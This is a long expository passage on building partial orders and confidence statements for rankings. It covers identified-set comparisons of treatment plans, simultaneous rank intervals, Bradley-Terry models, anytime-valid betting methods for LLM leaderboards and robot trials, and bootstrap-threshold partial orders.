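where W_k is the value of plan k, q is the list of type shares, and A_k is a row of ones and zeros that picks out the right types. The proportions that appear in the data, such as the fraction of people offered training who took it and then found work, are also sums of type shares. The data therefore impose a set of linear equations, Bq = p, where p lists the observed proportions and B is another table of ones and zeros. There are usually many more types than equations, so many different lists q fit the data exactly.

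For each pair of plans, the analyst then looks for the list that is least favourable to plan k:

L(k, j) = the smallest value of W_k − W_j over all q that fit the data

This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software solves quickly. If L(k, j) is above zero, plan k is better than plan j on every list that fits, and Han draws an arrow from k to j. If L(j, k) is above zero, the arrow goes the other way. If neither is above zero, the pair is unresolved.

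The arrows always form a partial order. If k beats j and j beats m on every list, then k beats m on every list, and a cycle would require some plan to be better than itself. Han calls the result *sharp*, meaning that adding another arrow would require a further assumption. All this treats the observed proportions as exact, so with a finite sample we also need confidence statements.

Han (2019), in a working paper of the same title, tried the method on simulated data. The eight plans form 28 pairs, and each pair needs one program to find the smallest gap and one to find the largest. Each program had 65,536 types and 60 equations from the data, and took less than a second. Han assumed that a treatment never helps some people and harms others with the same history, but did not assume whether it helps or harms. Two plans were undominated. Both train everyone, and they differ only over the diploma.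 When Han removed the instrument for training, a third plan was also undominated.

Assumptions of this kind add arrows because ruling out some types leaves fewer lists that fit. Chen and Xie (2022), in *Personalized Subsidy Rules*, obtain a partial ranking of subsidy rules by combining assumptions about how benefits vary among people with data on who takes up a subsidised programme. If they also assume that the people who gain most take up the programme first, they can sometimes find the best rule without knowing exactly how much everyone gains.

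### Why the method bounds differences

A simpler procedure would find the lowest and highest possible values of each option and place one option above another when its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Han warns that this misses comparisons that the data support.

Suppose one option is worth q and another is worth q − 0.1, where q is an unknown number between 0.3 and 0.6. The first option is better by 0.1 whatever q is. But the simple procedure, which compares the ranges of possible values, leaves the pair unresolved because the first option's range, 0.3 to 0.6, overlaps the second's, 0.2 to 0.5. It allows for the first option being worth 0.3 while the second is worth 0.5, which can't happen because the same q determines both values.

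Comparing ranges can produce only an interval order, which cannot contain two separate chains with no comparisons between them, but bounding differences can produce such chains. For example, if A is worth q, B is worth q − 0.1, C is worth r and D is worth r − 0.1, where q and r are separate unknowns between 0.3 and 0.6, then all four ranges overlap. Bounding the differences places A above B and C above D but leaves the other four pairs unresolved, as with the two leagues.

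### Undominated options that are never best

Someone choosing a plan mostly wants to know which plans could be the best one. A plan that is strictly best in some possible case must be undominated, since nothing beats it in that case. However, an undominated plan may not be best in any possible case.

An option can be undominated in the partial order and still never be best. Let X be worth q, Y be worth 0.4 and Z be worth 1 − q, where q could be anything from 0 to 1. In each pair, either option could be better, so no pair is resolved, the partial order is empty and all three options are undominated. But q and 1 − q add up to 1, so at least one of X and Z is worth 0.5 or more, which is always more than Y.

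Checking the possible values of q gives the orders that can actually occur:

| Value of q | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | ZYX |
| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | ZXY |
| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | XZY |
| Above 0.6 | XYZ |

An empty partial order is compatible with all six strict orders of three items. The two that put Y first are impossible here. (Y may still be a sensible choice, since it guarantees 0.4 and either of the others could be worth nothing. Criteria based on regret take account of this.)

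Han's published article states that the plans that could be optimal are exactly the undominated plans, and leaves the proof to a supplement. The proof in Han's working paper starts from an undominated plan. For each rival, there is some list of type shares on which the plan does at least as well as that rival. This is correct, but Han then infers that there is a single list on which the plan does at least as well as every rival at once. The example shows that this step can fail. Y is better than X when q is 0.3 and better than Z when q is 0.7, but no value of q makes it better than both. The example also has the features that the proof relies on, since the values are linear in q and the possible values of q form an unbroken range.

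The special features of Han's treatment model do not guarantee the equality when the policymaker has ruled out some of the plans, which Han allows for budgetary or institutional reasons. Suppose the policymaker will give everyone a diploma and cannot afford to train everybody. Three plans remain: train nobody, train only those in work, or train only those out of work.

Imagine that 80% of the population already has a diploma, that half of these people are in work before the training stage, and that a lottery with full compliance decides who is trained. In both halves, 70% of those trained are employed afterwards, against 30% of those not trained. The data say nothing about how the other 20% of the population would fare with a diploma. It is possible that all of them would later be employed if left untrained and unemployed if trained. The plans' employment rates would then depend on whether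 these people would be in work just after getting the diploma:

| Plan | If they would be in work | If they would be out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | 44% | 44% |
| Train those in work | 40% | 60% |
| Train those out of work | 60% | 40% |

Training nobody beats one selective plan in the first case and the other in the second, so neither plan dominates it. But it can never beat both at once. Among people who already have diplomas, it yields 16 points less than either selective plan. It can gain at most 20 points from the remaining people. Each of them would go untrained under one of the two selective plans, so anyone who would be employed without training also counts towards one of those plans. At least one selective plan therefore gains at least half as much from this group as training nobody does, and against that plan, training nobody can make up at most 10 of the 16 points.

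The example would no longer refute the equality if the policymaker could also afford to train everybody. At least 56% of people would be employed under that plan, against at most 44% if nobody were trained, so training everybody would dominate training nobody. The example therefore refutes the equality for restricted sets of plans but leaves open whether it holds for the full set of eight.

The practical damage is limited because the undominated set contains every plan that could be strictly best. An analyst who reports it may keep too many plans but will not discard the right one. To find the extra plans, the analyst can run one further linear program for each plan, searching for a single list of type shares that fits the data and makes the plan at least as good as all its rivals at once. If no such list exists, the plan is never best.

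### When every compatible order is possible

The undominated items are exactly the possibly best ones when every compatible order can occur. Ertemel proves this for any finite partial order. If no item is above x, requiring x to be above every other item creates no cycle, so some strict order is compatible with the partial order and has x at the top.

Ertemel's own model meets the condition. In the model, a person ranks some options, then ranks them again after a prompt that draws attention to one consideration, such as long-run welfare. The prompt can reverse the order of two options only in favour of the one that is better on that consideration. Suppose the person's first ranking is ABC, and that C is best for long-run welfare, followed by A and then B. The prompt cannot put B above A, because A is better in the long run. It may leave C last, move it above B, or move it above both A and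 B. The second ranking could therefore be ABC, ACB or CAB, which are exactly the orders compatible with "A above B". A and C are undominated, and either could be first.

If A is above B in one league, C is above D in another, and nothing links the leagues, all six orders compatible with these rankings are possible. A and B could be far apart in strength and C and D close together, or the reverse. If each leader is exactly 0.1 ahead of the item below it, the partial order is the same but only four of the six orders can occur. ACDB would require C and D to fit between A and B, and CABD would require A and B to fit between C and D, but both gaps are the same size.

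Han's working paper and the published article both treat every compatible order as one that the data cannot distinguish from the true order. Taken as a general rule, this overstates the uncertainty, for the same reason that the equality fails. The orders compatible with the partial order include every order that fits the data, but they may also include some that do not.

### What a partial order forgets

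A partial order records the comparisons that hold in every possible case. It records each pair separately, so it cannot show facts that connect one unresolved pair with another. In the example with equal gaps, A is above C exactly when B is above D, so an analyst who learned the order of A and C would also know the order of B and D. The Hasse diagram shows two chains side by side but does not show this connection. A diagram of X, Y and Z also cannot show that, in every possible case, at least one of X and Z is better than Y.

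The loss can be severe. Suppose a treatment comes in three doses, and we know only that either more is always better or more is always worse. Only two orders are possible, high-medium-low and low-medium-high. These rank every pair in opposite ways, so the partial order is empty, just as it would be with no data. Yet we know that the medium dose is second, and that one reliable comparison of any two doses would settle the whole order.

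Rank intervals read from the partial order have this problem too. They would place the medium dose anywhere from first to third. Listing every possible order would keep all the information, but ten items have 3,628,800 strict orders and only 45 pairs, which is a good reason to prefer the partial order as a summary. An analyst who uses the partial order can still calculate each item's best and worst rank directly from the possible cases and print them beside the diagram.

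## Partial orders built from statistical tests

With a finite sample, an analyst who draws arrows like Han's also has to limit the chance of drawing a false one. The standard approach limits that chance for all the pairs together, and the same guarantee then covers every rank that a reader works out from the finished partial order. It has five steps:

1. Estimate the difference between every two items.
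2. Put an interval around each estimate, wide enough that in at least 95% of samples all the intervals contain the true differences at once. Statisticians call these *simultaneous* confidence intervals.
3. Keep the pairs whose interval excludes zero.
4. Add any comparison that follows from the others by transitivity.
5. For each item, count the items shown to be above it and the items shown to be below it.

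The counts give each item's rank interval:

best possible rank = 1 + number of items shown above it

worst possible rank = total number of items − number of items shown below it

For A, B and C, the difference is how far the winner's share exceeds 50%, in percentage points, and each interval extends 2.39 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Pair | Estimated lead | Simultaneous interval | Supported? |
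|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | −6 to 18 | No |
| B over C | 10 | −2 to 22 | No |
| A over C | 20 | 9 to 31 | Yes |

A has nothing above it and one item below it, so its rank is between 1 and 3 − 1 = 2. B has no supported comparison in either direction, so its rank is between 1 and 3. C has one item above it and none below, so its rank is between 2 and 3.

If all three intervals contain the true differences, every comparison kept in step 3 is true and every rank interval contains the true rank. The familywise error rate is therefore at most 5%. Step 4 doesn't raise it, because anything that follows from true comparisons is also true. Step 4 is useful when A and C have each met B but not each other.

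Comparisons of scores on a single scale are always transitive, but "usually beats" may not be, as in Condorcet's cycle. An analyst who tests each pair directly is therefore also assuming transitivity in step 4. If the supported comparisons form a cycle, either at least one of them is false or the items have no common order, and the analyst should report the cycle instead of a ranking.

### How wide the intervals must be

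*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the procedure with estimates of upward mobility between generations in five American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. Some of the estimates are much more precise than others.

| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | Shown above it | Shown below it | Rank interval |
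|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | None | All four others | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | Linton | Albany | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | Linton | Albany | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | Linton | None | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | Linton, Gordon, Trenton | None | 4 to 5 |

Gordon and Jordan lead Albany by similar margins, 0.112 and 0.082. If the estimates are independent, Gordon's lead is about 11 standard errors but Jordan's is only 1.6, so the order of Jordan and Albany is unresolved.

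Five items form ten pairs, so the Bonferroni correction would require each difference to exceed 2.81 standard errors. This is stricter than necessary because the differences share estimates. If Linton's estimate is too high, for example, all four of its leads are too large, and errors that tend to occur together add less to the chance of at least one error than separate errors would. With five independent and equally precise estimates, the exact threshold is 2.73 standard errors. The gap between the two thresholds is wider when the differences are more strongly correlated.

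Mogstad and colleagues estimate the threshold with a *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. For each imitation sample, the analyst recalculates every difference, measures in standard errors how far it has moved from the original estimate, and records only the largest movement among all the pairs:

largest movement = max over pairs (j, k) of |new difference − original difference| / standard error

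After many repetitions, the method sets the threshold for every pair at the value that 95% of these maxima fall below. It allows the estimates to be correlated and to differ in precision, and it remains valid when some items are equal or nearly equal. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on large samples.

A stepwise version can settle more pairs from the same data. After the first round, the analyst removes the settled pairs, recalculates the threshold from the remaining pairs, and tests those again. The threshold usually falls because it is based on a maximum over fewer pairs. The analyst repeats these steps until a round settles no more pairs.

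The error rate stays at 5% despite the extra rounds. Before the round in which the first false claim would appear, only true claims have been removed, so the set that determines the threshold still contains every possible false claim. The threshold is therefore at least as strict as one calculated from the possible false claims alone, which would already keep the chance of an error to 5%.

There are six possible claims about the order of A, B and C, two for each pair. Sture Holm's 1979 version of the stepwise idea is simpler and needs no bootstrap. It starts with a threshold of 2.39 standard errors. Once "A above C" is established, five claims remain and the threshold falls to 2.33. B's lead over C is only 2.0 standard errors, so the second round establishes no further claims.

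Counting both directions matters because a ranking specifies which item is higher, and that can be wrong even when the items do differ. The error rate of an ordinary two-sided test includes only differences found between equal items. The error rate for a ranking also has to include pairs put in the wrong order. Mogstad and colleagues handle this by testing "A is no better than B" and "B is no better than A" as separate hypotheses.

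### One item's rank or every item's rank

An interval for Trenton's rank alone requires testing only the four differences that involve Trenton, while a set of intervals for all five ranks requires testing all ten. The Bonferroni threshold is 2.50 standard errors for four differences and 2.81 for ten. With 100 items, the number of differences rises to 99 for one item's rank and 4,950 for all the ranks, and the thresholds rise to about 3.5 and 4.4 standard errors.

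The right interval depends on how the reader chose the item. A head teacher who wants to know where their own school ranks can use the narrower interval. A newspaper that searches the whole table for the most surprising result needs the wider ones. If it printed 100 separate 95% intervals, up to five could be expected to miss the true rank, and the surprising results might well be among them. In the five-zone example, the two kinds of interval happen to be identical.

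One-sided intervals are enough to find which zones could be in the top two, because a zone is ruled out only if at least two others are shown to be above it. Mogstad and colleagues find that Linton is the only zone that could be first and that every zone except Albany could be in the top two. These sets may hold many more than two zones because they must contain all the truly best ones in at least 95% of samples.

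The guarantee needs only valid intervals for the differences. Mogstad and colleagues point out in a 2021 version of their paper that the same steps therefore apply to treatments, rules for assigning them, and forecasting methods.

### Why resampling the ranks does not work

A more obvious method is to bootstrap the ranks themselves, but Mogstad and colleagues show that the resulting ranges can miss the true rank far too often when three or more items are equal or nearly equal. The method re-ranks the items in each bootstrap sample and reports the range that contains 95% of each item's ranks. The OECD has published such ranges for the countries in its PISA school tests.

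Suppose 100 items are exactly equal, with equally precise estimates. No item is better than another, so each has a true rank of 1. If one item happens to come out in the middle, its rank in the imitation samples will vary around the middle, and its range will be roughly 9th to 92nd, which excludes 1. As the number of equal items grows, the chance that the range covers the true rank falls towards zero.

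The bootstrap range would still leave out some possible places if tied items could share any place from 1st to 100th, instead of all 100 being called first by convention. The method based on differences would find no supported comparison in at least 95% of such samples and would report a range of 1 to 100 for every item.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a supported comparison

Published rankings often show an interval for each item's score so that readers can check whether two intervals overlap. This is a different test from checking whether the interval for the difference between the two scores includes zero.

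Take two independent estimates of 0.50 and 0.44, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.04. The intervals run from 0.46 to 0.54 and from 0.40 to 0.48, so they overlap. But the margin for the difference is not 0.04 + 0.04. Independent errors partly cancel, so it is

√(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057

The difference is 0.06, and its interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.117. As a single comparison, this is significant.

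Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates reaches about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Requiring no overlap is therefore like testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level. The rule does not adjust to the number of items, so it is too strict for one comparison and too lenient for hundreds. It can look like a sensible correction in a small table because 0.6% is, by coincidence, about the level Bonferroni would require for nine comparisons.

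Correlation makes the overlap rule worse. If two models answer the same exam questions, a hard question tends to hurt both, and

variance of the difference = variance of first + variance of second − 2 × covariance

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated models with fixed accuracies while varying the correlation between their answers. For a pair 7.5 percentage points apart, the variance of the difference on one question was 0.45 when the answers were independent and 0.14 when they were strongly correlated. The typical number of questions needed to establish the order fell from 28% to 9% of the 4,000 available. Each model's own interval would be the same in both cases, so comparing those intervals would not make use of the correlation.

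Mogstad and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Martin Klein and co-authors, which starts from simultaneous intervals for each item's value. In simulations, the earlier method generally gave much wider rank intervals. Individual intervals have a further problem with Bradley-Terry scores, because only differences between scores are meaningful. If an analyst fixes A's score at zero instead of fixing the average score, A's interval has no width, and the other intervals change too.

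Overlapping rank intervals are even less informative. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, describes two models as tied if their "rank spreads" overlap. The direct tests support only one comparison, "A above C", but A's rank interval is 1 to 2 and C's is 2 to 3, so under this rule they would be tied. The intervals overlap because each item could be second in some order, although they can't both be second in the same order.

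### What a model adds

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same 300 comparisons also support "B above C", because each item's results against A count as indirect evidence.

The table gives leads as differences in log-odds, the scale on which Bradley-Terry scores are additive. B's direct lead over C comes from B's 60 wins to C's 40. The indirect lead is A's lead over C minus A's lead over B.

| Pair | Direct lead | Indirect lead | Fitted lead | Direct z-score | Fitted z-score |
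|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| B over C | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| A over C | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The fitted lead is close to a weighted average of the direct and indirect leads, with twice as much weight on the direct one. The indirect lead is noisier because it combines the errors of two sets of contests, but including it still increases the information by about half, which cuts the standard error by nearly a fifth. For B and C, the indirect lead is also larger than the direct one, and the two effects together raise the z-score from 2.0 to 2.8.

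The partial order now has two comparisons, "A above C" and "B above C". Only the orders ABC and BAC are compatible with them, so at the stated error level C is third and A and B are each first or second.

The added arrow depends on the assumption that odds multiply, which these data can test only weakly. If the assumption is true, the direct and indirect leads of B over C should differ only by noise. They differ by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.36, which is consistent with the assumption. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the odds implied by the indirect route could be two and a half times the true odds, and this check would probably not reveal it.

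The assumption also changes what the ranking means. Suppose B and C each have a 50% chance of beating the other, while A has a 56% chance of beating B and a 70% chance of beating C. With equal numbers of contests for each pair, the model would rank B above C because B does better against A, and confidence in that order would grow with more data. The ranking would be correct about average results against this field but wrong as a forecast of the next contest between B and C.

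Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about robots in *AnyRank*. They construct three robot control programs, scored from 0 to 1 on each task. The first scores 1 on 30% of tasks and 0 on the rest, the second scores 1 on 70% and 0 on the rest, and the third always scores 0.8 or 0.9, averaging 0.85. If the analyst records only which program did better on each task, the second beats the third 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then ranks the second program first, with more confidence as comparisons accumulate, even though its average score is only 0.7.

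This problem comes mostly from using win counts, because a direct test of those two programs on the same wins would also put the 70% program ahead. When each item has a measurable score and the average is what matters, the analyst should compare the averages.

### Confidence diagrams

Chatbots are also difficult to rank on a leaderboard because one model may be better at law and another at medicine. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, give each model a score that varies with the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies separately at each prompt.

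Few comparisons concern the same prompt, so the method estimates the scores at each prompt mainly from comparisons on similar prompts. It places i above j only if the evidence shows that i is better on every prompt in the chosen domain. The test statistic is therefore i's smallest estimated lead over j in the domain.

To find the threshold, Wang and colleagues use a *multiplier bootstrap*. They multiply the gap between each actual result and the model's prediction by a random number from a standard normal distribution, then calculate how far these artificial errors would shift the scores. The largest shift over all remaining pairs and all prompts plays the same role as the largest movement in the ordinary bootstrap. A stepwise procedure then removes the settled pairs and repeats the test.

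The output is a Hasse diagram, called a *confidence diagram*. It is intended to have at least a 95% probability of being compatible with the true ranking. A diagram with no lines would always meet that standard, since every order is compatible with it, so a diagram's usefulness depends on how many lines the data support.

Because "above" means better on every prompt, a line may be missing either because there is too little data or because the order of the two models changes between prompts. If the order changes, more data would never add the line, and there may be no single true ranking to cover. The lines that do appear still hold for every prompt in the domain. Finding out which model is better on average would require a different test. Menendez and colleagues also let the ranking depend on the prompt, and attach confidence statements directly to the ranks.

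### Looking more than once

All the methods so far assume that the analyst chooses the sample size in advance and examines the results once. But people who run leaderboards watch them continuously, and may stop collecting data when the order looks clear or collect more when two items are close.

Each time the data are tested as comparisons accumulate, there is another chance of a false result, and stopping when the results look decisive tends to preserve the false ones. Even for a single pair of equal items, testing at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points during data collection gives about a 19% chance of finding a difference at least once. Correcting for the number of pairs does not account for this repeated testing.

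Khosravi and Huo measured the combined effect by simulating six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and recalculating the rank intervals at 200 evenly spaced looks. Since the models were equally accurate, any supported comparison was false. They tested the pairs with either an exact test or one based on the normal distribution, using Holm's correction at the 5% level. Over 5,000 runs, at least one false comparison appeared in 30% of runs with the exact test and 51% with the normal-based test. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

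Khosravi and Huo attribute the whole increase to repeated looking. That must be right for the exact test, but some of the difference between 30% and 51% probably comes from the normal approximation at early looks. Suppose that after ten questions, one model has been right and another wrong on five, and they have scored the same on the other five. The normal test gives a z-score of 3.0, just above the threshold of 2.94 for the 30 possible claims. But if the two models were equally good, the first would be the one that got all five right one time in 32.

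The worst case is when all six models are exactly equal. With two tied pairs and two other models, the exact test led to false statements in 9.7% of runs and the normal test in 18%. With no exact ties but some gaps of 0.4 percentage points, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%. The rate of false statements therefore depends on how many items are nearly equal, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

### Bets that measure evidence

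Methods that keep their guarantee at every look are called *anytime-valid*. Khosravi and Huo's version replaces the z-score with the winnings of an imaginary gambler. For each ordered pair of models, such as "P is better than Q", a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction f of it on every question:

- if P is right and Q is wrong, the money is multiplied by 1 + f
- if Q is right and P is wrong, it is multiplied by 1 − f
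- if both are right or both are wrong, it does not change

If P is no better than Q, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds one unit. The chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. The analyst can check after every question and stop at any time, because the limit covers the entire game.

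The size of the stake affects how quickly evidence accumulates but not the error rate. Suppose P alone is right on 21% of questions and Q alone on 19%. The bet on P is favourable, but a gambler who stakes a quarter of their money each time will go broke in the long run. This is because losing a quarter and then gaining a quarter leaves less than before. A gambler who stakes 3% will slowly get richer. Khosravi and Huo therefore divide the initial money equally among five gamblers, who stake between 3% and 50%, and use the total.

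In a simulation of six closely matched models, a fixed stake of 25% supported 6.5 of the 15 true comparisons on average after 5,000 questions and 7.0 after 20,000. The five gamblers together supported 14.0 after 20,000. But all five lose money in the long run if two models score differently on 40% of an unlimited stream of questions and their accuracies are less than about 0.6 percentage points apart. Even the smallest stake is too large for such a pair, so it will probably remain unresolved however long the evaluation lasts.

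### Eliminating whole orderings

Khosravi and Huo combine the bets on all the pairs by listing every possible ranking of the models, with ties allowed, and eliminating those that the bets contradict.

For each ranking, the method averages the money from the bets that should fail if that ranking is true. For example, if P and Q are tied above R, the bets on "P is better than Q", "Q is better than P", "R is better than P" and "R is better than Q" should all fail. The method permanently eliminates the ranking if the average reaches 20 (or 10, for an error rate of 10%). A comparison counts as supported once all remaining rankings agree on it.

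One of their examples uses the 10% level. The bet on P over R has grown to 60 units, the bet on P over Q to 42, and the bet on Q over R to 5, while the three opposite bets have lost everything. Three items have 13 possible rankings with ties. The one with P and Q tied above R comes closest to surviving among those that are eliminated, with an average of

(42 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 10.5

The three remaining rankings are PQR, PRQ, and P above a tie between Q and R. All three put P first, so "P above Q" and "P above R" are supported, but Q and R are unresolved. A Bonferroni correction over the six bets would require 60 units for each claim and would support "P above R" but not "P above Q".

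The error guarantee holds because one of the 13 rankings is the true one, and all the bets that count against it are fair or unfavourable. The average of those bets starts at one unit and has an expected value of at most one, even if the results are strongly correlated. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true ranking is not eliminated, anything that holds in all the remaining rankings must be true.

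Rank sets taken from the surviving rankings can also be narrower than intervals found by counting arrows, for the same reason as with the three doses of a treatment.

Listing every ranking is the obstacle, because eight models have 545,835 possible rankings. For larger sets, Khosravi and Huo use either an optimisation program that gets the same comparisons without listing the rankings, or a quick rule that may support slightly fewer comparisons. In simulations with six models, eliminating rankings supported about 7% more true comparisons than the Bonferroni correction after 500 questions and at most 3% more after 4,000, so most of the method's benefit comes from the bets.

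In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks at the data, this method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs. When the models were nearly equal but not tied, it supported an average of 11.6 of the 15 true comparisons after 2,000 questions, slightly fewer than the 12.0 supported by the methods that allow only one look. It also lets an evaluator stop testing each model as soon as that model's status is clear. In a simulation with 20 models, finding the top three this way took 22% of the full number of tests, compared with 84% when testing continued on all the models until the last one was settled.

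### Contests and robot trials

Khosravi and Huo's method requires every model still in the evaluation to answer the same questions, in an order that doesn't depend on the results. It does not cover contests in which judges choose between two answers, because those can produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The list of possible rankings would then not include the truth.

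Runzhe Gu and colleagues present SERPANT, a method for such contests, in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026). SERPANT also measures evidence with bets, and it uses earlier results to choose which models to compare next. According to Khosravi and Huo, it applies a Bonferroni correction to all the ordered pairs and only then uses transitivity to infer further comparisons. If the preferences contain a cycle, the direct claims therefore keep their guarantee, but the claims added by transitivity do not.

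Robot trials are expensive, so choosing what to test next matters even more. Badithela and colleagues give each pair of control programs a share of the permitted error. Once a pair is settled, its share passes to the pairs still unsettled. With three programs and a 5% limit, each of the three pairs could start with about 1.7%. After one pair is settled, the other two have 2.5% each, and the last pair has the full 5%. This is a form of Holm's method that allows continuous checking. In a simulation with ten programs and a 10% limit, it settled all 45 pairs in 3,259 trials, compared with 5,191 using a Bonferroni correction.

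The starting shares can also reflect a guess, such as one from a computer simulation of the robot, about which pairs will be easy to separate. A bad guess wastes trials but doesn't raise the error rate, provided the analyst fixes the shares before collecting any data. Even a good guess may save few trials. On a towel-folding task, a simulator whose results closely matched the real ones reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195.

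In AnyRank, Badithela and colleagues test each direction of a pair at the pair's full error share, reasoning that two programs will almost never have exactly the same average. If two programs did have the same average, the chance of wrongly separating them could be up to twice that share. Halving the share for each direction restores the stricter guarantee but requires more trials.

More methods for continuous checking appeared in autumn 2026, including *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026), which is for finding the top few models.

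## Partial orders built from degrees of support

Another way to build a partial order is to give each statement "a is above b" a degree of support and keep the statements whose support reaches a threshold. The support is usually the share of a large collection of rankings in which a is above b. These rankings can come from a bootstrap, which gives one ranking per bootstrap sample, or from a Bayesian analysis, which draws rankings in proportion to their posterior probability.

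If we re-rank many simulated versions of the 300 comparisons of A, B and C, A ranks above B in about 97% of them, B above C in 99.8%, and A above C in practically all. All three orderings therefore pass a 95% threshold, which gives the complete order ABC. However, the tests left A and B unresolved, even when using the Bradley-Terry model.

### Cycles and missing links

The statements that pass a threshold do not always form a partial order. When the rankings abc, bca and cab occur equally often, as in Condorcet's cycle, "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" each have support of 2/3. All three statements pass a threshold of 2/3 and form a cycle, while no statement passes a higher threshold.

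The links in a longer cycle can each have more support. If ten rankings are the ten rotations of one list of ten items, each link in the cycle has 90% support. No cycle among ten items can have more than 90% support on every link, because each ranking contradicts at least one link. With n items, a threshold above 1 − 1/n therefore rules out cycles, but few statements may reach it.

A threshold can also drop a comparison that the others imply. Suppose that in five rankings, abc appears three times, bca once and cab once. "a above b" and "b above c" each have 80% support, but "a above c" has only 60%. A threshold of 80% keeps only the first two statements, and transitivity then adds the third back.

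Neither problem arises when the rankings come from sorting scores whose errors are jointly normal. The lead of a over c is the sum of the leads of a over b and b over c, and its standard error is at most the sum of theirs. So a's lead over c, measured in standard errors, is at least as large as the smaller of the other two. Any threshold above 50% then gives a partial order without repairs. Estimated scores are roughly normal in large samples, so cycles arise mostly when there are few resampled rankings or the ranking method is erratic.

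### The lowest threshold without a cycle

Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Partial Orders*, wanted ranking software to be able to abstain on pairs it was unsure about. Their procedure works with any program that learns to rank from examples:

1. Draw k bootstrap samples of the training data and train one model on each.
2. Have each model rank the new items, and record the share of the k rankings that support each statement.
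3. Find the lowest threshold at which the supported statements, together with everything transitivity adds, contain no cycle.
4. Report the partial order at that threshold.

Choosing the lowest threshold that produces no cycles keeps the most comparisons. Lowering the threshold only adds comparisons, so a cycle at one threshold remains at every lower one. A binary search can therefore find the threshold, in about ten checks for 1,000 rankings.

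The published algorithm gets the same answer by treating a chain of statements as being as strong as its weakest link. It replaces the support for "a above b" with the strength of the strongest chain from a to b, whenever that is higher:

support(a, b) = max of support(a, b) and, over every c, min(support(a, c), support(c, b))

It repeats this until nothing changes. For the five rankings above, the values are:

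| Statement | Share of rankings | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b above c | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a above c | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| b above a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c above b | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c above a | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A cycle would appear as a pair with strong support in both directions. The algorithm therefore takes the smaller of the two final values for each pair, uses the largest of these as a threshold, and keeps only statements whose values exceed it. Here the threshold is 0.4, and the result is the complete order abc. With the three rotated rankings, all six values rise to 2/3, so none exceeds the threshold and the order is empty. If a fourth item d came last in all three rankings, the algorithm would place a, b and c above d but leave those three unordered among themselves.

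### Correctness and completeness

A program that may abstain can avoid all mistakes by ordering no pairs, so Cheng and his co-authors score it on two measures. Let C be the number of pairs it orders correctly and D the number it orders incorrectly.

correctness = (C − D) / (C + D)

completeness = (C + D) / (number of pairs that have a true order)

Correctness runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.9 means that 95% of the ordered pairs are right. If the true order is ABC, a partial order containing only "A above C" has correctness 1 and completeness 1/3.

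The first tests of the method used 16 data sets with two classes of cases, where the task was to rank the cases of one class above those of the other. Each test used ten resampled models. Abstaining did not lower the average correctness on any data set. Correctness rose by 0.024 on average, at a mean completeness of 84%, but the results varied widely.

| Data set | Correctness without abstention | Correctness with abstention | Completeness |
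|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 0.575 | 0.684 | 0.575 |
| Ionosphere | 0.722 | 0.771 | 0.814 |
| Breast cancer | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.578 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.808 |

On the sonar data, abstaining on about two-fifths of the pairs raised the share ordered correctly from 79% to 84%. Abstaining on a similar share of the breast cancer pairs brought almost no improvement. On the mushroom data, the method abstained on a fifth of the pairs even though the ranking was already nearly perfect. Disagreement among resampled models is evidently a more reliable sign of wrongly ordered pairs on some datasets than on others.

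In a second experiment, on eight data sets, the program ranked a fixed set of labels for each case. Completeness was at least 98.8% on every data set, and correctness rose by between 0.001 and 0.031. Abstention can't account for all of this gain. On the authorship data, correctness rose from 0.910 to 0.941 while the method abstained on 1.1% of pairs. Even if all of those pairs had previously been ranked wrongly, removing them would have raised correctness only to about 0.93. The rest of the gain probably came from combining ten models, which tends to improve a ranking with or without abstention.

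### How often a threshold lets through a false claim

The lowest cycle-free threshold depends on whether the rankings contradict one another, and even weak evidence may contain no contradictions. With only two items, the method orders them even if the resampled rankings split 51 to 49, and leaves them unordered only if the split is exactly even.

Fixing a higher threshold in advance helps less than one might expect. If two items are exactly equal, the bootstrap support for "a above b" in large samples is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Since either item may come out ahead, a threshold of 2/3 produces a false claim two times in three, and a threshold of 95% produces one time in ten. With equal items measured independently and equally well, the chance of at least one false claim at the 95% threshold is about 23% for three items and about 83% for ten.

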